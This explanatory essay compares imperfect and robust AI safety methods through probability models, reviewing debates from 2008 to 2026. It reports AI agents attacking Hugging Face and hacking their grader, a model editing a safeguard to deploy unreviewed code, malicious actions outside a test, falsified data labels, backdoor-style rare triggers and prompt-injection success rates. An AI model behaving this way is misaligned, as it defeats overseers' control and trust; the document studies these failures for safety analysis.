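# Choosing between an imperfect AI safety method and a robust one that may come too late

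## What the choice is and who faces it

Artificial intelligence (AI) safety is the field that tries to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, up to and including people permanently losing control of a system. Some safety methods are nearly ready but have flaws that engineers know about or suspect. Others could work much better but depend on research that may not be finished in time. Anyone choosing between them risks either relying on a flawed method that fails or having no method in place when one is needed, and both can lead to the same catastrophe. People have argued over this choice since at least 2013, when an early case for imperfect safety appeared.

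An *imperfect method* is a safety method that is likely to be ready in time but has a known or suspected chance of failing in use. A *robust method* is meant to work in every relevant case but may not be ready in time. (People often call this "perfect" safety in the debate.) "In time" means before the *deadline*, the point by which a safety method must be in place because a dangerous AI system will exist or somebody will deploy one. Nobody knows when the deadline will fall, and it can move.

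Each method has a *readiness probability*, the chance that its developers finish it before the deadline, and a *reliability*, the chance that the finished method prevents catastrophe for as long as people rely on it. The *baseline* is the chance that things go well with neither method in place. It is above zero because a powerful system might turn out harmless by luck. David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, has published something close to an estimate of the baseline. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, he cut his probability of human extinction from AI from 40–50 percent to 5–8 percent, even if alignment (the work of giving AI systems the aims their developers intend) makes no further progress. But his figure assumes today's methods and counts only extinction, so the baseline for avoiding catastrophe of every kind could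 be well below 92–95 percent.

### An example of each kind

Developers today rely on both training and monitoring. They start with a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a huge number of adjustable values called weights, and train it on human writing. They then apply reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that scores well and weakens behaviour that is penalised. Anthropic also wrote a "constitution" of principles to guide its Claude models. Researchers are adding systems in which weaker but better-behaved models monitor stronger ones.

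The argument that this will be enough assumes that developers can fail at alignment many times and learn from it. Transformer reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who used to work at the safety organisations FAR.AI and Redwood Research, argues they can, because progress has been smooth and no single new model will gain a decisive advantage. Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, agrees that safeguards can improve step by step along with the models, but he also says that the field is still doing alignment "on easy mode", since the models are not really superhuman yet. This weakens the argument considerably, because learning from failure works only while the failures are survivable, and nobody has tried these methods on a system far more capable than its supervisors.

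Christiano (2026) argues in *Returning to ARC* that penalising bad behaviour in training may produce a model that still seeks reward but tries harder to avoid the penalty. If such a model were powerful, it would have a reason to keep people from noticing the problem or taking back control. He estimates a 20–30 percent chance that existing methods break down before AI is broadly superhuman.

Something milder happened in the summer of 2026, when a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents (models that carry out tasks on computers by themselves) attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Amodei (2026) recounts in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that nobody had asked for the attack, which had nothing to do with the agents' task, and that the agents also tried to hack the "grader" that scored their performance. Amodei is Anthropic's chief executive, so he is describing a competitor's failure, but he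 adds that less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Paul Christiano now directs, is working on a method of the robust kind. The work starts from a limit on testing. Matolcsi (2025), in *Low Probability Estimation*, imagines a developer who can run a model on 10,000 inputs and has a detector that flags catastrophic actions. If catastrophe is rarer than 1 in 10,000, the tests will probably show no failures. To illustrate, if the true rate were 1 in 100,000, the developer would have about a 90 percent chance of seeing no failures, but ten million uses of the model would cause about a hundred catastrophes on average. Rare failures can also become common when circumstances change. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is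 2032.

ARC hopes to calculate a network's risk from its internal structure. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) describes a pipeline in which researchers record each new piece of structure as it forms in the weights during training. They feed that record and a description of the inputs the model will meet into an estimator, which calculates the probability of catastrophic failure without running the network on examples. Developers then train the model further until that probability is acceptably small. Researchers watch the training rather than only examine the finished weights because most cryptographers believe that someone can scramble any program so thoroughly that no one can learn anything from its code beyond its inputs and outputs.

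The estimator's rule is never to assume that unseen behaviour resembles seen behaviour. Winer illustrates it by estimating an average score for the whole numbers up to 2³⁰, about a billion, where a number scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. If someone checked 1,000 numbers and found that 520 scored +1 and 480 scored −1 (invented figures), a pollster would estimate the average as 40/1,000, or 0.04. Winer instead starts from a reasoned guess that the two kinds balance out and counts the 1,000 checks as evidence only about the numbers checked, which gives 40/2³⁰, or roughly 0.00000004. Under the same rule, ten thousand harmless answers from an AI model are evidence only about those answers, and confidence about the rest has to come from analysing how the network computes.

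ARC still has far to go. It has an algorithm that estimates the average output of a multilayer perceptron, one of the simplest kinds of neural network, with less computation than sampling needs. That result holds on average over possible settings of the weights, but the networks that matter have weights full of learned structure, and Winer concedes that ARC does not fully understand a single non-trivial problem of that type. He also says that ARC has spent very little time on real-world data, and that the most neglected part of the agenda is the question of what behaviour to train towards. Christiano gives ARC about a 10 percent chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes human researchers obsolete, which is in effect a readiness probability.

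Even a finished version might not be flawless. A method's *probability of non-perfection* is the chance that it contains a flaw when people believe it has none. *ARC's research agenda*, a critique by an outside mathematician, reports a possible flaw described by Matolcsi, who used to work at ARC. A scheming model could hold back until it sees an extremely rare trigger, such as the correct factors of a particular enormous number. Its estimated chance of causing a catastrophe would then stay below any threshold a developer could use. The report is second-hand, but the problem is clear without it, because a tiny probability of catastrophe on ordinary inputs is little reassurance if somebody can supply the trigger on purpose.

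### Four tools for the calculation

**Expected value** is the sum of an option's possible results, each multiplied by its probability. Christiano thinks that ARC's work over the next few years, counting some smaller benefits, might cut the risk of an AI takeover from, say, 20 percent to 19.6 percent. To illustrate with numbers that are not his, if success would halve the risk, a reduction of 10 percentage points, and ARC's work raises the chance of success by 4 percentage points, the expected reduction is 0.04 × 10 = 0.4 points. The calculation uses the *change* in the chance of success, which is smaller than the chance itself if somebody else might have succeeded anyway.

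**Conditional probability** is the chance of one thing given another: P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B). A method's reliability is conditional because it is the chance that the method works given that it is ready. So a robust method with a 10 percent chance of being ready and a reliability of 95 percent has only a 9.5 percent chance of being both ready and effective.

A longer example shows why the condition matters. It uses 25 percent, the middle of Christiano's range, as the chance that existing methods break down. It also assumes, for illustration, that takeover follows in half of those cases, and that in 15 percent of the remaining cases takeover follows because developers apply workable methods badly. The total risk is then 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.75 × 0.15, or about 24 percent, and nearly half of it comes from cases where existing methods could have worked. Christiano also notes that methods that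 do not fundamentally break down can still fail through poor implementation.

Two events are **independent** if learning whether one happened doesn't change the probability of the other. The chance of both equals the product of their separate probabilities only if they are independent. If two monitors each miss 10 percent of attacks, and their misses are independent, 1 percent of attacks get past both. If the same trick works on both monitors, as much as 10 percent can get past both, in which case the second monitor adds nothing. Engineers call this a *common-cause failure*, one flaw or event that defeats several safety layers at once. Christiano expects failures of monitoring and control methods to be highly correlated. They may all stop working at the point where people can no longer recognise malicious behaviour even when someone points it out.

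A **hazard rate** is the chance per unit of time that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. If a safety method has a 1 percent chance of failing catastrophically in each month of use, its chance of failing within a year is about 11 percent (1 − 0.99¹²), and within five years about 45 percent. A reliability figure therefore means little unless we know how long the method has to last. This example assumes a constant rate, which is probably too optimistic if the AI systems grow more capable while the method stays the same.

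### Three decision-makers

A researcher chooses what to work on, and because that choice is close to all-or-nothing for one person, it depends on how much difference one more researcher would make. Transformer reports that Garriga-Alonso quit his safety job because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. Christiano instead passed up many other options to lead ARC. Yet he also believes that the large majority of alignment work should go into scientific understanding, with only a bit of effort for fundamentally new methods. These positions are compatible because a neglected project can be the best place for the next researcher even if it deserves only a small share of the field. He also sees a significant probability that ARC, if it fails, will find out within 6 to 12 months, so he could lose less time than on a ten-year commitment with the same odds.

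Funders can back both kinds of method at once. A project with a 10 percent chance of success looks poor alone, but ten such projects, if they are independent, have a 65 percent chance of producing at least one success. Christiano uses this reasoning when he says that if every safety project with similar resources were equally promising, some of the gambles would succeed. But if all ten projects depend on the same doubtful assumption, the chance stays close to 10 percent regardless of funding. A funder can also pay for a *fallback*, a method to use only if the preferred one is not ready. Training and monitoring could be the fallback for ARC's method. Christiano also describes ARC's approach as a backup, but in case the existing methods break down.

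The developer decides later, once a particular system exists, whether to deploy it with the safeguards at hand. By then it is known which methods are ready, and the developer can wait, which the researcher and the funder cannot. Its own decision to deploy can set the deadline. Waiting costs revenue and may hand the lead to a competitor, while much of the harm from a wrong decision would fall on people outside the company. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) shows how partial a wait can be. After the Hugging Face incident, the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. In August, it restricted work on its new Astra model because the model might have critical cyber capabilities. Over the following week, the computing power used for Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2 percent, but researchers moved much of their work to other models,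 which offset about 85 percent of the fall.

### Why the question is pressing in late 2026

Developers now say openly that safety work may not keep up with AI progress. On 6 September OpenAI announced that it had an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It also reported strong progress towards an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Such a system could also do safety research, but OpenAI wrote that it "cannot assume" that alignment and safety will keep pace. Its chief scientist called at the same time for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules, as Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*. That month Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, warned that within 6 to 12 months a swarm as misaligned as the one that attacked Hugging Face could be capable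 of taking over the entire internet. He argued that even an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. In November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still called a halt infeasible and undesirable, but proposed legal speed limits. By the end of that month Anthropic had announced that it would wait 14 days before using new frontier models to improve future ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). OpenAI had proposed that developers show sufficient safeguards before they pass successive capability thresholds, according to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026). All of these warnings come from companies with a lot of money at stake. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public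 when Amodei asked everyone to slow down. Karpf doubts that the industry should police itself, but he agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the danger worse.

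## Comparing the two methods in one calculation

The worry that safety work will finish too late is much older than the companies' warnings. In 2013 the Singularity Institute (SI), a small non-profit that soon became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), hoped to develop a complete theory of safe AI and build a system from it before anyone else built an unsafe one. Fox and Sotala (2013), in *Evaluating the feasibility of SI's plan*, argued that SI would probably not finish in time and that a less ambitious kind of safety was a better choice.

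SI led in theory because almost nobody else was working on it, but Fox and Sotala saw no reason to expect it to lead in building anything. Rival projects such as OpenCog were assembling big, messy systems from heuristics, rules of thumb that often work but aren't guaranteed to. A team that accepts such shortcuts has fewer constraints and should finish first. Later that year, in Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), someone explaining MIRI's strategy similarly said that the fastest route to artificial general intelligence (AGI, an AI with abilities as broad as a person's) is probably a "massive kluge" of existing techniques, very different from a system designed for safety from the start. That prediction has held up well, since today's leading systems are neural networks that nobody derived from a theory of safety.

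Fox and Sotala would prefer a 40 percent chance of achieving a method that offers 40 percent safety to a 10 percent chance of achieving 100 percent safety. They gave no source for these figures, which are best read as illustrations, and did not multiply each chance by the level of safety it would bring.

### Readiness times reliability

The chance that a method is both ready and effective is its readiness times its reliability. Call the robust method's readiness *a* and its reliability *r*, and the imperfect method's readiness *b* and its reliability *q*. If there is no hope without a method, the chance of a good outcome is *ar* for the robust method and *bq* for the imperfect one:

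- Robust: 0.10 × 1.00 = 0.10
- Imperfect: 0.40 × 0.40 = 0.16

The imperfect method wins by 6 percentage points, although catastrophe still follows 84 percent of the time.

The figure of 100 percent can mislead people because it applies only if the robust method is ready. Psychologists have studied a similar mistake. UNSW's *Certainty and Pseudo-Certainty* describes a game that has a 75 percent chance of ending at once with no prize. Before the game starts, players must choose whether they will get a certain $3,000 or an 80 percent chance of $4,000 if they pass that stage. The overall choice is between a 25 percent chance of $3,000 and a 20 percent chance of $4,000. People tend to favour the $3,000 option more in the two-stage game than when they see the overall chances. Tversky and Kahneman illustrate this "pseudocertainty effect" with similar problems in *The Framing of Decisions and the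 Psychology of Choice*.

In the game, ignoring the first stage doesn't change which option has the higher expected winnings, because both options have the same 25 percent chance of getting past it. But the two safety methods have different chances of being ready, so anyone who ignores readiness compares 100 with 40, when the right comparison is 10 with 16.

If the other numbers stay the same, the robust method becomes the better choice once its chance of being ready exceeds 16 percent, or once the imperfect method's reliability falls below 25 percent, because 0.40 × 0.25 is 0.10. More generally, the robust method is better if *ar* > *bq*, or equivalently if *a/b* > *q/r*. In the example, the robust method is a quarter as likely to be ready, so the imperfect method is better only if it is more than a quarter as reliable.

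Fox and Sotala doubted that 100 percent safety exists, since a proof can contain a mistake and any real system involves compromises. A commenter who had worked in cryptography recalled a theorem in a major peer-reviewed journal that turned out to be false when a student tried to implement it. If the robust method were 90 percent reliable, it would need about an 18 percent chance of being ready in time to be the better choice, instead of 16 percent. If it were 50 percent reliable, it would need a 32 percent chance. So a modest doubt about the proof matters less than doubt about whether the method will be ready.

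The imperfect method's reliability matters more, and Fox and Sotala knew that their argument depended on it. They granted that a heuristic system might be hopeless if a hard takeoff was certain, meaning that the first AGI would improve itself to superhuman intelligence almost immediately. In that case the pure theory would be worth pursuing even if it was unlikely to be finished in time. But they didn't think anyone could be certain of a hard takeoff, and they argued that an intuitive probability of 99 percent really means 70 percent.

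The result depends on the size of that discount. If heuristic methods have a 99 percent chance of disaster, their reliability is at most 1 percent and the product is 0.004, far below the robust method's 0.10. If the chance of disaster is 70 percent, reliability could be 30 percent and the product 0.12, slightly above the robust method's. Even 30 percent is generous, because the 70 percent covers only an immediate explosion, and a system could avoid that and still fail later. If one in six of the remaining cases went wrong in some other way, reliability would fall to 25 percent and the advantage would disappear. SI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky thought the true reliability was far lower still, and replied that methods that seem 40 percent safe to their inventors can have no chance of working.

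Another commenter used numbers closer to Yudkowsky's view: a one-in-a-million chance that an AI without a safety proof turns out safe, and a 1 percent chance that the team with the proof finishes first. Under the same rule, the robust method's product is 0.01, about ten thousand times the imperfect method's 0.000001. But the commenter added that realistic odds would depend mostly on the chance that the pessimistic estimate is wrong. For example, suppose there is a 5 percent chance that it is wrong and that heuristic methods are in fact 40 percent reliable. Their average reliability is then about 2 percent, and their product is about 0.02, twice that of the robust method. With these numbers, the robust method comes out ahead only if one is more than 97 percent sure that the pessimistic estimate is right.

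### Adding the baseline

Multiplying readiness by reliability sets the chance of a good outcome to zero when no method is ready, though things could still go well. Fox and Sotala wrote that an imperfect safety measure is better than nothing, but they never said how likely a good outcome is without any safety measure.

Let *u* stand for the baseline. The robust method is ready with probability *a*, and the chance of a good outcome is then *r*. With probability 1 − *a* it isn't ready, and the chance of a good outcome is *u*. The total is:

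*ar* + (1 − *a*)*u* = *u* + *a*(*r* − *u*)

The total for the imperfect method is *u* + *b*(*q* − *u*) by the same steps. Both totals start from *u*, so the better method is the one with the larger remaining term:

*a*(*r* − *u*) against *b*(*q* − *u*)

Each term is the chance that the method is ready multiplied by its improvement over the baseline. If *u* is zero, the terms reduce to *ar* and *bq*.

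With Fox and Sotala's numbers unchanged and an illustrative baseline of 30 percent, the robust method's total is 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.30, or 0.37. The imperfect method's total is 0.16 + 0.60 × 0.30, or 0.34. Changing only the baseline has reversed the ranking.

With a baseline of 30 percent, 30 of 100 possible futures go well without any safety method. The imperfect method is ready in 40 futures and saves 16 of them, where luck would have saved 12, a gain of 4. The robust method is ready in 10 futures and saves all of them, where luck would have saved 3, a gain of 7. With a baseline of zero, the gains would have been 16 and 10. A higher baseline reduces the imperfect method's gain by more because that method is ready more often, and each time it is used it replaces a chance that things would have gone well anyway.

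The two methods tie when the baseline, *u*, equals (*bq* − *ar*) / (*b* − *a*), which is 0.06 / 0.30, or 20 percent. Both totals are then 0.28. The robust method has the higher total when the baseline is above 20 percent. The readiness it needs to beat the imperfect method falls from 16 percent at a baseline of zero to about 13 percent at 10 percent and about 6 percent at 30 percent. If the baseline reaches 40 percent, the imperfect method adds nothing because it is no more reliable than luck.

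One caveat to this result is what the 40 percent means. The formula treats reliability as the total chance of a good outcome once the method is in place, including cases that would have gone well anyway. Someone might instead mean that the method averts 40 percent of the catastrophes that would otherwise happen. With a baseline of 30 percent, such a method, when ready, would raise the chance of a good outcome to 58 percent (0.30 + 0.70 × 0.40). The imperfect method's total would then be about 0.41 against the robust method's 0.37, so the imperfect method would still have the higher total.

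If reliability means the share of the danger that a method removes, the baseline never changes the ranking, because the gains, *bq*(1 − *u*) and *ar*(1 − *u*), share the factor (1 − *u*). Fox and Sotala's phrase "promise of safety" could mean either this share or the total chance of safety, so anyone who uses an estimate of reliability has to ask its author which one it is. Here reliability means the total chance.

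Even with this definition, a high baseline doesn't always favour the robust method. Suppose the baseline is 90 percent, the imperfect method would raise it to 95, and the robust method would raise it to 100. If their chances of being ready in time are still 40 and 10 percent, the imperfect method gains 0.40 × 0.05, or 2 percentage points, and the robust method gains 0.10 × 0.10, or 1 point. The imperfect method is better because it delivers half of the robust method's improvement and is four times as likely to be ready. In general, it is better if (*q* − *u*) / (*r* − *u*) exceeds *a/b*, as long as the robust method improves on the baseline. This form of the rule is probably the most useful for someone who, like Dalrymple, thinks that AI will most likely go well. For such a person, a 40 percent reliable method would be worse than none, and they need to compare how much of the remaining risk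 each method would remove.

### When the baseline is close to zero

People who expect almost certain disaster face the opposite case. An exchange about this case took place in 2008 in the comments on *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (Yudkowsky, 2008). In that essay, Yudkowsky wrote that he had mistakenly argued for going ahead with his AI plans without full knowledge of the risks, and that the plans would have been fatal if he had carried them out. He concluded that he shouldn't proceed until he knew positively that it was safe.

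Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, objected that a robust solution would take longer than building the first powerful AGI. He argued that Yudkowsky's group was one of many and was attempting a harder version of the problem with fewer of the available methods. Most of the AI researchers Legg talked to about safety thought the idea was nuts, so whoever finished first would probably have taken no precautions. He would rather somebody switched on a machine that "will only probably kill us" than one that almost certainly would. He advised making the first powerful AGI as safe as possible, since it was likely to be the one that mattered.

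In Legg's argument, the baseline is whatever a careless rival would build. Another commenter, Yvain, similarly wrote that an AI built with Yudkowsky's incomplete knowledge of safety would already be more likely to be friendly than one from a competitor who had never considered the matter. The formula uses the same *u* for both methods, but the baseline may be lower for the robust method if a team's work on it leaves careless rivals to build the AI. If the baseline falls from 30 percent to 20 percent for the robust method and stays at 30 percent for the imperfect one, the totals are 0.28 for the robust method and 0.34 for the imperfect one, so the imperfect method wins again.

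Vladimir Nesov, who defended Yudkowsky's position, replied to Legg with an extreme example. He argued that if people know a plan has some chance of success, say above 1 percent, they already have a design for a safe AI, though maybe not a very good one, and they should use it if doom is otherwise 99.9 percent likely. The calculation supports him, because the plan raises the chance of a good outcome from 0.1 percent to 1 percent, a tenfold improvement. If the chance without the plan were 30 percent, the same plan would lower it to 1 percent.

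Nesov and Legg agreed that a poor chance is better than a worse one, but they disagreed about whether anyone had a plan with even a 1 percent chance. Nesov stressed the word "know" and later explained that "maybe it'll work, dunno" did not count. Yudkowsky called Nesov's comment a good reply. The demand for proof therefore looks less absolute than Legg took it to be, since even its defenders would accept a terrible plan in a desperate enough situation if they had good reason to believe it had a 1 percent chance.

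Nesov compared the 1 percent plan with doing nothing, but comparing it with a robust method gives a different answer. Suppose the plan is ready now, so that *b* is 1, and the robust method would be fully reliable. The plan's gain is 0.01 − 0.001, or 0.9 percentage points, and the robust method's gain is *a* × 0.999. The robust method is the better choice if its chance of being ready is above about 0.9 percent. At 2 percent, waiting for it gains more than twice as much as using the plan. A very low baseline is a reason to use a bad plan only when there is almost no chance of a better one, which is presumably why Nesov wrote of *impending* doom.

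MIRI, whose plan Fox and Sotala criticised, has since become much more pessimistic about readiness. In its *Mission and Strategy Update* (January 2024), MIRI called it very unlikely that the alignment field would progress quickly enough to prevent human extinction. In its end-of-year update (December 2024), it added that an extinction-level catastrophe was extremely likely unless governments joined in an international effort to suspend frontier AI research. These views imply a low *a* and a low *u*, which on Fox and Sotala's figures would strengthen the case for an imperfect method. But MIRI, which had begun to scale back its own alignment research in late 2020 and 2021, turned mainly to informing policymakers and the public. That choice is consistent with its views if MIRI also thinks that imperfect methods would almost never work. Every number in the calculation would then be close to zero,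 so choosing the better method would gain very little, and postponing the deadline might gain more.

### A ranking or a fixed limit

The calculation finds the better of two options, but the better one may still be unacceptable. Yudkowsky wrote in his 2008 essay that even the best of the available projects could still get everyone killed. *Bounding the impact of AGI* instead proposes a fixed limit on risk, taken from safety engineering in other fields. For example, a reasonable guideline for radioactive equipment is to keep its emissions several orders of magnitude below natural background radiation. The paper argues that only mathematical proof can bring the risk from AGI within tolerable limits.

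Fox and Sotala's two options both fail such a test by a wide margin, and a developer who can decline to build the system should probably refuse both. But the test is little help to a researcher who can't stop others from building it. Legg objected that Yudkowsky's group was in that position. For such a researcher, 16 percent is still better than 10 percent, though both are very bad.

Both approaches treat the outcome as a pass or a fail. Tim Tyler objected to this in the comments on *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, arguing that the future could turn out better or worse by degrees. The formula can allow for degrees if *r*, *q* and *u* stand for the average value of the outcome, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best, instead of the chance of avoiding catastrophe. A method that always preserved 40 percent of what people value would then score the same as one with a 40 percent chance of preserving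 all of it. Many people would prefer the guaranteed 40 percent, and an average doesn't capture that preference.

The table below applies the formula to several cases. Both methods have the same baseline, and reliability means the total chance of a good outcome. The first row uses Fox and Sotala's numbers. The last two use Nesov's 1 percent and 99.9 percent, and the other changes are illustrations.

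| Case | Robust method: ready / reliable | Imperfect method: ready / reliable | Baseline | Total with robust | Total with imperfect | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 10% / 100% | 40% / 40% | 0% | 10% | 16% | Imperfect |
| Robust method more likely to be ready | 20% / 100% | 40% / 40% | 0% | 20% | 16% | Robust |
| Imperfect method less reliable | 10% / 100% | 40% / 20% | 0% | 10% | 8% | Robust |
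| Higher baseline | 10% / 100% | 40% / 40% | 30% | 37% | 34% | Robust |
| Higher baseline, better imperfect method | 10% / 100% | 40% / 60% | 30% | 37% | 42% | Imperfect |
| 1 percent plan, almost no hope of a robust method | 0.5% / 100% | 100% / 1% | 0.1% | 0.6% | 1% | Imperfect |
| 1 percent plan, slight hope of a robust method | 2% / 100% | 100% / 1% | 0.1% | 2.1% | 1% | Robust |

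## Estimating how often the imperfect method will fail

Fox and Sotala assumed that an imperfect method could be 40 percent reliable. In the comments on their post, Yudkowsky gave two reasons to think that a method given such a figure would almost certainly fail. First, he argued that an AI that improves itself will change its own program many times, and if every change has a separate chance of corrupting its goals, at least one corruption is nearly certain over a billion changes. Second, he argued that people who are content with 40 percent will never examine their design closely enough to find out that its real chance of working is close to zero.

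### How small risks add up

Suppose that every use of a safety method has the same small chance, *e*, of ending in catastrophe. A use could be a conversation, a task, or a change that the AI makes to itself. If the errors are independent, the chance of getting through *n* uses is:

(1 − *e*)ⁿ

A method with an error rate of one in a million is about 37 percent reliable over a million uses and about 0.005 percent reliable over ten million. To be 90 percent reliable over a billion uses, a method needs an error rate of about one in ten billion. Even 40 percent reliability over a billion uses requires a rate of about one in a billion, so Fox and Sotala's figure may be more demanding than it sounds.

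An error rate of one in a trillion per change would leave a 99.9 percent chance of making a billion changes without a failure, so Yudkowsky wasn't quite right that *any* independent chance of failure adds up to near-certainty over that many changes. He also assumed that the risk per change doesn't shrink. If an AI gets better at checking its own changes, the total risk can stay small however many changes it makes. For example, if the first change has a 1 percent risk and each later change has half the risk of the one before, the chance that anything ever goes wrong is about 2 percent. But the risk could also grow if the changes become too complicated for anyone to check.

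A billion changes would probably require very fast self-improvement, which Fox and Sotala doubted would happen. Today's process is much slower. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner) describes an experiment in which Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 produced the training data for an early version of a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8. If each generation of AI trained the next, and each handover had an illustrative 1 percent chance of corrupting the new model's goals, there would be an 82 percent chance that none of the first twenty handovers did so. Ordinary use is more likely to create a billion opportunities for failure, because one popular model can carry out an enormous number of tasks.

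### A single hidden flaw

Yudkowsky thought that because computer chips behave so predictably, it might be possible to use exact methods that don't take a new risk with every change. He did not claim that his approach would be perfectly safe. An exact method could still contain a mistake, but the mistake would be there from the start or not at all. If there is a 10 percent chance of a mistake that is certain to be fatal, the method is 90 percent reliable whether people use it once or a billion times.

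Some flaws are there from the start but rarely matter. Let *p* be the chance that the flaw exists (the probability of non-perfection) and *f* the chance that an existing flaw causes a catastrophe in any one use. Reliability over *n* uses is then:

(1 − *p*) + *p*(1 − *f*)ⁿ

If there is a 10 percent chance (*p*) that the method has an error rate (*f*) of one in a million, and otherwise it never fails, the chance of no failures over a million uses is about 94 percent. That chance never falls below 90 percent, however many times the method is used. If the method were certain to have the one-in-a-million error rate, the chance of no failures would be 37 percent over a million uses and would keep falling towards zero with further use.

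The same reasoning applies when nobody knows the error rate. Putting the average of the possible rates into the formula makes a method look worse than it is. Suppose the rate is equally likely to be zero or two in a million. Over a million uses, the chance of no catastrophe is 100 percent if the rate is zero and about 14 percent if it is two in a million, so the overall chance is 57 percent. Using the average rate of one in a million would give 37 percent. Over ten million uses, the correct answer is 50 percent, and the average rate would give 0.005 percent. This happens because a second catastrophe adds nothing to the first, so much of the extra risk in the bad case falls on futures where one has already happened.

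Tests of *prompt injection*, in which someone hides instructions for an AI model in a web page or other content it reads, show a pattern of this kind. VentureBeat reports that when Claude Opus 4.6 operated a computer through its graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 percent of the time. If attempts were independent, at least one success in 200 attempts would be practically certain, but the measured figure was 78.6 percent, or 57.1 percent with safeguards. Some situations seem to be much harder to attack than others. The risk accumulated, as Yudkowsky argued, but more slowly than the formula for independent errors predicts.

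Developers also distinguish known failures from flaws that may be hidden. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) separates known misalignment, unknown misalignment that depends on context, and unknown misalignment that is pervasive. Anthropic can measure how often the known kind occurs, but it has to estimate how likely it is that the pervasive kind exists. It considers severe pervasive misalignment "very unlikely". If that judgment is wrong, the company thinks its other protections are only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe, so safety depends mostly on the flaw being absent.

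### Whether low standards hide flaws

Yudkowsky's claim about people is harder to test because he gave no examples of the hopeless ideas that their inventors had rated at 40 percent.

Yudkowsky was right that a careless search proves little. Suppose a design has a 60 percent chance of containing a fatal flaw, and a quick check would find such a flaw only one time in ten. If the check finds nothing, the chance that the design is sound rises from 40 percent to just 43 percent. If a thorough search that would find the flaw nine times in ten also finds nothing, the chance rises to 87 percent. But this doesn't show that the initial 40 percent should have been close to zero. To show that, one would need to know that thorough searches nearly always find a fatal flaw in designs of this kind, as Yudkowsky believed he had seen happen.

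Today's developers don't fit his description very well. They rely on imperfect methods, but they look hard for flaws and publish many of them. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Six days later, it amended the model's safety document, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), to stress that a lack of observed failures does not establish reliability.

Developers can look hard for problems and still miss them, though. After investigating cybersecurity incidents that involved its models, Anthropic wrote that its pre-release auditing "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". The company has since added tests for the behaviour but says the most concerning behaviour is still hard to identify before release. This supports Yudkowsky's view that people overestimate the reliability of imperfect methods. It gives less support to his explanation, because the auditors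 did look and still missed the problem.

### What testing can show

Suppose a developer runs *N* tests and sees no failures. If the error rate is *e*, the chance of that result is (1 − *e*)ᴺ. This chance is 5 percent when *e* is about 3/*N*, and smaller when *e* is higher. So after 3,000 tests without a failure, the developer can say with 95 percent confidence that the error rate is below about one in a thousand.

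Showing an error rate of one in ten billion would take about 30 billion tests without a failure. If each test took a minute, one computer would need about 57,000 years and ten thousand computers nearly six years. A significant change to the model could require running all the tests again.

A model that passes a million tests without an error could still have an error rate of three in a million, which would give it only a 5 percent chance of getting through a million uses without an error. To be 95 percent confident that this chance is at least 90 percent, the developer needs about 28 error-free tests for every expected use. The 5 percent figure is a pessimistic limit, not a best guess. Someone who began by treating every possible error rate as equally likely would, after the million tests, give the model about a 50 percent chance of getting through the million uses. Much higher confidence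 would need other evidence, such as knowledge of how the model works inside, which ARC hopes to provide.

Small samples can also hide damage. Chen and colleagues used AI agents to develop training methods that reduce misbehaviour, and rejected any method that significantly reduced the model's other abilities. One check scored how well the model followed instructions on 200 prompts. The best methods lowered this score for all ten kinds of misbehaviour studied, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. All of them still passed, because the check could not reliably detect a drop of less than about 11 to 13 points. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the check could rule out a collapse but could not show that the model's abilities were unchanged.

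### Current failure rates

Developers cannot stage a real catastrophe as a test, so they count milder failures. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, based partly on a large simulation. OpenAI took 54,218 tasks from its own employees' past coding sessions and had each model produce a new final turn, while another AI model imitated the software tools' responses. An automated monitor then graded any misbehaviour from 0 to 4. Grade 3 covers behaviour that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting data from cloud storage without asking.

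Astra received 34 flags at grade 3 or above, and Sol received 73. In one case, a safeguard blocked the deployment of unreviewed code, and Astra changed the safeguard to allow an exception. Neither model received a grade 4 flag, which marks behaviour that is part of a broader misaligned plan. With 54,218 tests, the absence of grade 4 flags is still compatible with such behaviour occurring in about one in 18,000 tasks.

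Outside testers found higher rates in situations they had designed to be difficult. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Astra simulated hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to be available by accident. When the instructions did not mention the internet, Astra took malicious actions against targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, gave Astra a simulated research task on the welfare of AI models. Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, while Sol did so in 36 of 100. When the instructions explained the harm that inaccurate data would cause, Astra falsified none in 20,000 runs.

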